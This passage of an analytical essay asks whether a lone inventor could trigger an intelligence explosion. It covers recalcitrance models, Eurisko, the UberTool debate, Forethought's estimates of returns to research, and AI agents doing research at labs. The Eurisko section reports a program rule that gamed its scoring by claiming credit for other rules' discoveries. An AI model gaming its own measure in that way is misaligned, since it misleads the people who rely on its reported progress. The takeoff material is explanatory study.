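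Before the threshold, people do all the work. As the program improves, it begins to contribute. Its contribution becomes significant early in a one-person project, because a program that does the work of two researchers triples the total effort, whereas it would add only 0.2 per cent to a laboratory of a thousand. But the one-person project is then still doing only the work of three researchers.

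What happens afterwards depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the program's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the program improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows even though the program is doing all the work. An explosion in the full sense requires recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom considered the case where it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a program twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and would be infinite after 18.

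So a program can take over its own improvement completely and still improve very little. The formula organises the question but doesn't predict what recalcitrance will be.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko is the best-known early program that revised its own rules, and Lenat wrote most of it himself. He got the idea after its predecessor, AM, began making fewer useful discoveries. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version". By combining and altering concepts, it arrived at counting, multiplication and the prime numbers, but later it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were worthwhile fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent after about 200 discoveries,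 which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance had risen more than sixfold.

Lenat concluded that AM's rules suited sets but not the arithmetic that AM had moved on to. He therefore stored each of Eurisko's rules in the same form as any other concept, so that the program could apply its rules to the rules themselves.

Its great success was at Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat describes the method in *EURISKO* (1983). He typed in 146 concepts from the game. The program designed two fleets, simulated a battle, listed the differences between winner and loser, and proposed rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked those rules against earlier battles, then designed new fleets to decide between the remaining rules. After some 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 slow, heavily armoured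 ships, while most human players brought about 20 big ones. The fleet won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on the crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

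Eurisko couldn't work well without Lenat. After about every 12 hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40, and thought neither could have won alone. Lenat also had help from the researchers W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, who worked with him to reduce AM's 243 rules to 50, and from an electrical engineer at Stanford, who judged the circuits that Eurisko designed.

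Eurisko did worst at changing its own code, the ability that matters most here. It found that one of two commands for testing equality was faster, and began swapping it into its code. A few swaps helped, but most were bugs. Lenat had also let it rewrite the control code that decides what to work on next, which he reports "has always resulted in bugs". In mathematics it produced 11 useful new rules in about 500 hours, but no powerful ones specific to the subject.

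It also had trouble judging its own work. One new rule quickly reached nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. The rule looked for other valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat had to put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it. Another new rule was to delete all machine-made rules as terrible, but it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

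Lenat blamed the bugs on the fragility of large programs, in which almost any random change breaks something. Eurisko made useful changes only to code he had divided into small pieces with a known purpose. Modern AI can write and repair large programs, so this is a much smaller obstacle now. The rule that took credit for other rules' work is an example of a more lasting problem. A program that improves itself needs some measure of improvement, and it may learn to raise its score on that measure without getting better.

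The evidence about Eurisko is thin for such a famous program. The tournament had witnesses, so the wins are fairly certain, but nearly everything about how the program arrived at its fleets comes from Lenat. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a 2009 LessWrong post, complained that nobody had ever confirmed his results or, as far as its author knew, seriously tried. Lenat never released the code and later said he had kept no copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, reports that the code turned up in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, which had kept Lenat's files behind a password until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has posted a version in *EURISKO* that runs on a modern computer with a revived copy of the original programming system. A proper check is now possible, but it would have to show how far the program gets without Lenat deleting its mistakes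 every morning.

### UberTool

In the 2008 part of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson began his objection to self-improving AI with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good for making better versions of one another. UberTool keeps the improvements secret, uses each generation of tools to build the next, and plans to reveal itself once its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

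Hanson's real-world example was Engelbart, who had a skilled team and the most powerful invention of the century to work with. Yet the team's tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson couldn't think of any small team that had suddenly become powerful in this way. He asked why, if UberTool is not a reasonable plan, anyone should expect such a plan to work for a small team of AIs or a single AI.

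Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had improved the wrong part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much better than retyping a page, but most of the labour of writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments, which a word processor doesn't help with. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold the share of the work spent struggling with a typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would really be 2 per cent.

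He made a similar calculation for the company as a whole. A firm like UberTool gets most of its progress from outside, through chips, software and published science. If it produces only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5 per cent. If it produced half, the same gain would speed it up by 25 per cent.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split. UberTool's first improvement might make its staff 50 per cent more productive, the next 10 per cent and the one after that 1 per cent. Progress would then stall at about 1.67 times the original productivity (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01), too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. He thought an AI would be different if it could do more and more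 of the intellectual labour that otherwise happens outside it.

Hanson thought the estimate for computers was too low. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the gain counted only to the extent that it went into making still better tools, and that office work contributed little to that.

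This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, but it implies that a program would have to do almost every kind of work that goes into improving AI before its gains could build on one another. A lone inventor's project is in a worse position than UberTool, because nearly everything it runs on comes from other people. The program could perhaps take over the research on algorithms and the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought so important, but it couldn't make chips without factories. The modern argument therefore concerns improvements in software alone, with the number of chips held fixed.

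### How long each doubling takes

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the key issue the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Economists can measure something similar with r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research put into it so far doubles.

To double the software once more, researchers must then multiply the total research by 2^(1/r). If r is 1, twice as much research is needed for each doubling as for the one before. But if AI is doing the research, doubling the software also doubles the research it does in a year. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is the same as

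2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Progress speeds up at r = 1.2, where each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and slows down at r = 0.8, where each takes about 19% more.

Forethought used this kind of model in 2025, but also accounted for researchers duplicating one another's work when they work at the same time, and for research needing experiments as well as thought. With compute fixed, doubling the AI labour therefore makes research much less than twice as fast. Forethought multiplies the exponent by 0.3 to allow for this, which brings all the factors closer to 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and that r stays constant.

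| r | Each doubling, simple model | Ten doublings | Each doubling, Forethought's exponent | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | 1,500 years | 1.37 times as long | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 1.05 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months | 0.97 | 9 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months | 0.86 | 6 months |

Forethought's range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It puts the chance that r is above 1, at least initially, at about 60 per cent.

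Forethought's estimate starts from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image-recognition programs doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought doubled this figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raised it to 4 to include improvements that come after the main training run. It then cut the figure to 3 because past researchers had more compute each year, and to 1.7 because they could also look for methods that work only on larger machines. The last cut, to 1.2, allows for good ideas getting scarcer before the process begins.

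Only the 1.4 is a measurement, and it is for image recognition. Without the two upward adjustments, the same steps give about 0.4, the bottom of the range. Forethought acknowledges that the inputs involve a lot of guesswork.

Even if r starts at 1.2, the acceleration needn't last. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limit, where r reaches zero. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings in efficiency needed to reach that limit. But Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient after AI takes over the research.

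Its overall estimate, from August 2025, is a chance of about 60 per cent that the process would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent for more than ten. The much faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is what the start of such a process might look like, but it isn't enough to determine r, which also depends on how much research and computing went into the improvement.

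The most common objection is that experiments would limit the pace. In Forethought's equations, extra thinking can always make up for a lack of computing, though at a worsening rate. But in real research, some waiting may be unavoidable. If a tenth of the time goes on training runs that nobody can shorten, even an infinite number of researchers would make the work only ten times faster. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion could continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. AI researchers surveyed about this were less pessimistic. Five of them guessed how much a huge supply of AI labour would speed up AI progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. Five answers that far apart are weak evidence, but all five researchers expected some speedup.

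### The same process on eight chips

Forethought's calculation was for a large laboratory. The result is very different for one person with far fewer chips, because the number of chips limits both how many copies of the AI can run at once and how many experiments they can do.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and can run 30,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That equals 900,000 human researchers. An inventor who has exactly the same program but rents eight chips can run two or three copies, which do the work of about 72 people. This partly keeps the promise of the one-person scenario, since the inventor has gained a research department without hiring anybody. (The eight chips would cost about 210,000 dollars a year at the price Karpathy paid.)

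The laboratory has 12,500 times as many chips as the inventor. In Forethought's growth equation, research speed varies with experimental compute and with the number of copies, each raised to the power 0.3. Having less compute therefore slows the inventor by a factor of 12,500^0.3, or about 17, and having fewer copies does the same, for a combined factor of about 290. Forethought takes the recent doubling time of software to be three months and expects AI researchers at a laboratory to make progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes the laboratory 11 days and the inventor nine years.

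Both projects have the same r, so both speed up by the same percentage at each doubling. If r stayed at 1.2, the laboratory would complete ten doublings in about 98 days and the inventor in about 77 years. The nine-year figure isn't reliable, because nobody has tested these equations on projects that differ so much in size. But the error would have to be very large for the inventor to be competitive.

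The inventor needs a much more efficient program. If it took a thousandth of the computing power of the laboratory's program to train and run, eight chips would do the work of 8,000. If the remaining improvements were no harder to find, the first doubling would then take about 52 days, which one person could wait out. With money for only a few machines, the inventor must already have an efficient theory before self-improvement can help.

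### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion have never justified the growth they assume. Exponential growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. An explosion needs faster growth that continues for a long time. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and one model projected that it would become infinite in 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at about 11 billion.

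Thorstad also has specific reasons for expecting AI progress to slow down. Physical resources run short, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and good ideas get harder to find. Adjusted for inflation, every billion dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than 40 new drug approvals in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as much research effort. Bostrom had supported his assumption of falling recalcitrance by supposing that roughly constant effort produced a similar rate of improvement, but Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant.

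He is right about Bostrom's use of the history. But the same figures are rather encouraging for self-improvement. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years makes about 21 doublings in transistor counts, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which corresponds to an r of 5. If chips had been designing their successors, and a chip with twice the transistors had been twice as good a designer, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. Returns to research can be much lower in other fields, as they have been in drug research.

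Thorstad's best argument targets the weak point in that calculation, the assumption that doubling the transistors doubles the designer's ability. Computers had 33 million times as many transistors on a chip in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anybody would call them 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly steady gains in performance. If intelligence grows that slowly compared with whatever researchers are doubling, even repeated doublings of the software might not have dramatic effects.

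Part of this depends on the choice of scale. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Forethought avoids having to measure intelligence by counting software as doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. That gives "doubling" a definite meaning, as Thorstad demands. But deciding how many extra copies a cleverer AI is worth still takes guesswork, and the first of the upward adjustments to r came from that guesswork.

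Thorstad's argument weakens the one-person scenario less than it weakens the intelligence explosions he has in mind, because the scenario doesn't require a takeoff within months. He mentions a lone inventor once, writing that if AI is a single clever insight away from superintelligence, a single programmer in a basement might start and finish the explosion. He objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that AI is only one insight away.

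### A takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes tries to supply that kind of evidence with his argument from the brain, which makes self-improvement much less important. He expects a sharp takeoff even if the program never rewrites its own code. If the remaining research takes only the 0 to 30 person-years he guesses, people can do it themselves.

The program would still improve, but by learning. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours without any change to its code. A more general learner might master engineering or AI research in a similar way, without needing a better design at every stage. Progress would then depend less on r, and Eurisko's trouble with its own control code would hardly matter.

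The program would still need a way to tell good work from bad. The rules of chess determine who has won, but research has no such rules, so a program learning to do it might learn to get credit for work it hadn't done, as Eurisko's rule did. AlphaZero also used thousands of specialised chips to play its practice games. Byrnes hopes for a far more efficient learner, so the inventor would need an unusually good theory as much as before.

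## AI agents in place of colleagues

An inventor whose program is still far below the self-improvement threshold no longer has to do all the work by hand. Anyone with a credit card can rent AI agents that write code, run experiments and look for mistakes, which is much of what colleagues on a research team do for one another. But agents are better at some parts of the work than others. They are also built by companies with thousands of staff, so it is debatable whether someone who relies on them is working alone.

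### A compiler for 20,000 dollars

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes one of the best-documented attempts to have agents write a large program by themselves. In early 2026 he set 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a processor can carry out. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes into a shared version. It claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name, so that no other agent would start on the same task. No agent was in charge. Whenever one finished, a loop started a new session, in which the agent usually picked the next most obvious problem.

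Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a compiler of 100,000 lines for just under 20,000 dollars. It could build a working copy of Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard suites. COCOMO, a formula for estimating programming labour, gives 25 person-years for a program of that length, even on its setting for easy projects.

Carlini specified a few points of the design but put most of his effort into the tests. An agent can work unattended only if it has a reliable way to check its progress, and if the tests are wrong, it will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, the agents began breaking old features whenever they added new ones, so Carlini had to build a stricter system for checking each change.

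The agents also got stuck on Linux. A test suite contains hundreds of separate problems, so each agent can take a different one, but building Linux is a single task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established compiler he knew to be correct. The test compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't run, the fault was somewhere in that selection. The agents could then work on different files and find different bugs.

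The finished compiler has serious faults. The code it produces is less efficient than what GCC produces with every optimisation turned off. It needs GCC for one small part of building Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of assembling a program were unreliable. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because repairs often broke something else. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that design and stewardship become more important as agents automate implementation.

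A C compiler is an unusually well-defined task. The language has a written standard, other people had already written the test suites, and the agents could use GCC to get the right answers. A very good programmer can also do a version of this job without agents. Fabrice Bellard, the author of QEMU, wrote a small C compiler and in 2004 used it to compile and start a slightly modified Linux.

Agents have since helped to write the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 170 times as long as the compiler. A program could check every step of that work too, but people looking for a theory of intelligence have to rely on rougher tests.

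### Experiments overnight

The usual rough test of an idea is to train a small model and measure how well it predicts text. Karpathy had been doing this by hand to improve nanochat, and in March 2026 he released autoresearch, which has an agent do it instead. Karpathy (2026) introduces it with a fictional history from a future in which swarms of agents do all the research and claim to have reached the 10,205th generation of the code. In autoresearch itself, the agent repeats the five-minute cycle that Karpathy used to run himself, keeping each change that improves the result and discarding the rest. According to Karpathy's announcement, quoted in Garry's List, the code is about 630 lines long and needs one graphics card. The person edits only a text file of instructions on how to do research, and the agent edits only the code.

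An agent can run at most 96 five-minute experiments in an eight-hour night. Karpathy's chips cost 3 dollars an hour to rent, so the night would cost 24 dollars, plus the price of the agent. Karpathy left the agent running for about two days, and it tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. This progress took very little human effort, though all of it came from adjusting an existing design.

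In a five-minute test, a change that slows learning at first but helps later will look like a failure. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts at the same test will also find some changes that pass by luck, so Karpathy's check on a bigger model matters. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a stand-in that takes less compute, such as the performance of a smaller network. A lone inventor would therefore need a measure that takes little compute but still tracks general intelligence, and choosing one may take as much insight as developing the theory.

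Agents have become very good at problems that have a clear score. Extracts from an Anthropic report, posted on the link blog skybrian-links, describe a small research task in which Claude had to make code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

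### How much of the research agents do

The AI companies use agents heavily, and their figures give some idea of how far agents can replace staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80 per cent in May 2026. In *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Infobae (2026) reports from a securities filing that Claude was writing over 90 per cent of code contributions by September.

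Research involves more than code, so Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The company had its own models rate the work on a scale from Epoch AI that distinguishes collaborating with people from leading the work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

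These figures warrant some caution because a Claude model is not an ideal judge of how much Claude contributed. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give independent evaluators access to the data. Even an accurate percentage would measure the amount of work rather than its value, since Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks but supply less than a quarter of the important ideas.

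Evidence from OpenAI supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents were still doing less work than the people.

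METR spent eleven weeks investigating how all this activity had affected the pace of progress at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the investigation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. But Anthropic's private estimate was similar, at just below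 two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

Claude writes nine-tenths of the code, and progress is perhaps twice as fast. These figures are compatible because coding is only part of a researcher's work. If coding took half of a researcher's time and agents reduced that to nothing, the researcher would get twice as much done, however much code the agents wrote. Kwa (2026) looked at Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. This is Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree.

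Doubling each researcher's output doesn't double progress, because the researchers still share the same chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, which the Redwood author finds far too pessimistic.

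### More code, few more programs

Studies of ordinary programmers have found a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180 per cent increase, programmers were putting more than twice as much coding activity into each release as before.

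*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them. This is fairly good evidence that the agents weren't simply producing faulty code faster. But developers who have to double a count can split the same work into smaller changes, and a firm has little reason to reverse a change that works but nobody needed.

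A lone inventor needs no customers or manager's approval, and so would avoid some of the delays that hold up a release. Other delays would remain, such as deciding what is worth building. If a researcher chooses the wrong idea, agents that work three times as fast will only make it fail sooner.

### What the person still does

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Making these decisions takes little time compared with carrying them out. Setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work, according to the extracts from Anthropic's report. If it were 5 per cent, one person who did nothing else could direct as much work as 20 people used to do. The Decoder describes a more extreme future that Anthropic has considered, in which a hundred people do the work of ten thousand.

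In theory, this division of labour suits the lone inventor very well. The inventor supplies a few important ideas, and agents do everything else. But it works only if the inventor has good judgement. Colleagues in a company would argue against a bad idea, while a team of agents will pursue it as diligently as a good one.

Agents may soon supply some of the judgement as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, and the lone inventor's most important decision is which theory of intelligence to work on for several years.

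Reviewing takes more time than setting directions, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic. At 300 lines an hour, reading the 100,000 lines of Carlini's compiler would take about eight weeks of full-time work, four times as long as the agents took to write it. Carmack imagines an AGI program of 30,000 lines, which would take two and a half weeks to read. One person could therefore read all the code of a small seed AI, but not every version the agents produced along the way.

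An inventor could also have agents do the reviewing. Carlini had one agent merge duplicated code and another criticise the design as an experienced programmer would. This gives a person working alone some of the second opinion they would otherwise lack. But 16 copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes, and some of the worst bugs in AI research don't cause tests to fail. The model that Hugging Face trained with the wrong random numbers kept learning, but less well than it should have. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, says it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done. He was concerned that programmers might deploy software they had never personally verified.

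### Whose work it is

A person who directs rented agents fits the literal definition of the one-person scenario. But existing software was left out of the count because other people had finished their work before the project began. Unlike a library, which does only what its authors wrote it to do, an agent solves problems during the project that its makers never saw.

Carlini's experience shows how much can depend on the makers. He had tried the same project with every model in the Claude 4 series. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. Carlini improved his methods too, but the person and the goal stayed the same, and he blames the remaining faults on the limits of the model. The people who trained Opus 4.6 thus did a great deal to make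 the compiler possible, though probably none of them was thinking about Carlini's project. (He also thanks eight colleagues by name and "many other people across Anthropic", so even the direct human help wasn't all his own.)

One way to divide the credit is to ask whether another competent person could have got the same result by giving the same agents a similar instruction. That is probably true of the compiler, but less clear for the Riemann proof. Claude failed when Sumner asked for a proof and succeeded months later with Alpöge, which suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, although Claude may also have improved in between.

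An inventor with an original theory of learning would pass this test even if agents wrote every line of the program, while somebody who typed "build a superintelligence" and waited would fail it. The cases in between are harder. Suppose an inventor gets nowhere for three years, then rents a newly released agent and succeeds within a week using the same instructions. The new human work that made the difference was done at the company that built the agent, just as an outside paper published in the ninth year of a project can supply its decisive idea.

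Agents therefore make the scenario technically easier to satisfy but less interesting as a claim about individuals. Good's successors wanted to know whether one mind could contain everything needed to start an intelligence explosion. A person who starts one with rented agents relies on the work of the thousands of people who built them, and shows only that one person can do the last part of the job.

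### Starting from a downloaded model

In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both forbade customers from using their models to develop competing ones. A company that rents out agents can also raise its prices or withdraw a model at any time. An inventor who downloads an open-weight model avoids most of these problems and can modify the model.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best rented ones. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

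A gap of 20 points matters more when the inventor can't tell success from failure. Suppose a project takes ten such tasks in a row, with nobody catching mistakes. A model that succeeds 85 per cent of the time gets through all ten about 20 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 65 per cent of the time does so about 1 per cent of the time. With a reliable test after each task, however, the weaker, cheaper model can try again. If its failures are independent, two tries succeed 88 per cent of the time, for a fifth of the price of one try with the better model. The weaker model is therefore good enough for work that can be tested, such as compilers and proofs, but it is at its greatest disadvantage in open-ended research, where the inventor most needs help.

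A large model is also expensive to run, even when the download is free. Just holding the biggest version of Llama 3 in memory takes eleven chips like Meta's, which would cost about $290,000 a year to rent at Karpathy's price. Training it further takes considerably more memory. Smaller models cost much less to run and train but are less capable.

Open-weight models also make the problem of credit harder to avoid, because even without the inventor's contribution, there would still be a model only months behind the best in the world. As these models improve, less work remains to reach superintelligence, so the person who completes the work can claim a smaller share of the achievement.

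### Greater reach, same rivals

Agents have extended what one person can do. In 2010, an inventor who understood learning theory but not chips or compilers had to spend years studying them or find someone who had. Today the inventor can pay to use an agent that has that knowledge. People are also giving agents more valuable work as the agents improve. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent over seven months and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25 per cent, based on comparisons with freelance job postings.

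In this respect agents help an individual more than a large laboratory, which already employs people with all those skills. But laboratories have the same agents, plus stronger unreleased models and far more chips to run them on. They also use agents on a scale few individuals could afford. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was running more than $600 worth of them a day at the prices outside customers pay, and each of the top tenth was running more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a year for the median researcher and $1.75 million for each of the top tenth. OpenAI presumably pays much less, since it runs its own models.

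If we generously count a day of an agent's work as equal to a day of a person's, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 3.1 agent-days for each of their working days does roughly the work of 4,100 people. An inventor who can afford as many agent-days per working day does the work of 4.1 people, so the laboratory is still a thousand times ahead. An inventor who can afford only a tenth as many does the work of 1.31 people, and the laboratory's lead grows to more than three thousandfold.

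## Whether one person could finish, and finish first

A lone inventor would have to finish within a working life of about 40 years, and before anyone else. Whether 40 years is long enough depends on how much work there is, but rivals could finish decades before the inventor retired.

### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes's estimate is the most favourable to a single career. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive version of a new kind of AI and superintelligence. By contrast, he says, AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. If the true figure were 2 million, one person would need 50,000 40-year careers.

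*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that covers this stretch, estimates how many years, rather than person-years, a fixed number of human researchers would take with a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI. It starts from an AI that can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human programmer, only faster and cheaply. The median estimate is four years from there to an AI that matches the best human researchers, with a 15 per cent chance that the first AI would already match them. The medians for the next two steps are 19 years to an AI far better than any human researcher and another 95 to superintelligence. Together these come to 118 years, though adding medians isn't strictly correct. Seventeen thousand people working for that long would put in about 2 million person-years, which is one way to get a figure like the one Byrnes mentions.

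These are rough guesses. The 80 per cent range for the last step alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The authors say they relied heavily on intuition, and they published a new model in December 2025. They also never expected people to do all this work. In their forecast, AI makes research five times as fast at the start and 2,000 times as fast by the end, so the 118 years shrink to about one. A lone inventor would need the same help from AI but could afford to run far fewer copies of it.

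Byrnes's figure has a different problem, because *Foom & Doom 1* starts counting only when the new approach is "clearly relevant to AGI". By then many people believe that it will soon lead to AGI, or use it for intellectual work, or have seen it do something useful that language models can't. Byrnes says that reaching this point takes a lot of work, and he expects it to be most of the total. His AI would have no head start from imitating people, and any flaw that could keep it from superintelligence would probably also keep it from becoming relevant.

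He gives no number for this earlier and larger part, but he says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's learning method. The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years therefore covers only the last part, and an inventor starting from a first idea would have to do an unknown amount of work before that.

Even the last stretch may be too long for one person to win. Byrnes expects it to take two years at most. Thirty person-years of work in two years requires 15 people, so somebody working alone could keep to his schedule only if the work came to two person-years or less. Suppose it comes to ten. The inventor needs ten years, while a group of 20 that hears about the approach and loses half its time to coordination needs one. The inventor would have to keep the approach secret, which is difficult if it has already impressed people. (Byrnes himself thinks that superintelligence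 may well arrive while its developers are still testing and before they have released anything, so secrecy isn't out of the question.)

One reader of Byrnes's post doubted that the last stretch would be short. A recipe small enough to fit in the genome could still contain 20 innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful before the later ones existed. A researcher who had found only a few might have an AI that was impressive but extremely expensive, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker, and would still have most of the innovations left to find.

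Another reader replied that people needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler working engines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answered that an AI missing essential parts wouldn't do anything that language models can't, so it wouldn't have reached the point where his estimate starts. His estimate then holds because it excludes the work of finding those parts, but someone starting from the first idea would still have to do that work.

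Byrnes also expects neuroscience to help. Once people understand in outline how the brain learns, he thinks they can look up the details in existing papers, which he estimates at 100,000. Reading one a day would take 274 years, so a lone inventor would have to rely on AI agents to search them. A laboratory could also use agents for this.

### Captain Nemo and the specialists

Hanson compared a local takeoff to Captain Nemo's small group, which works in isolation and still gets far ahead of the rest of the world. People outside can divide up the work and copy whatever succeeds, while Nemo and his companions have only what they can think of and build themselves.

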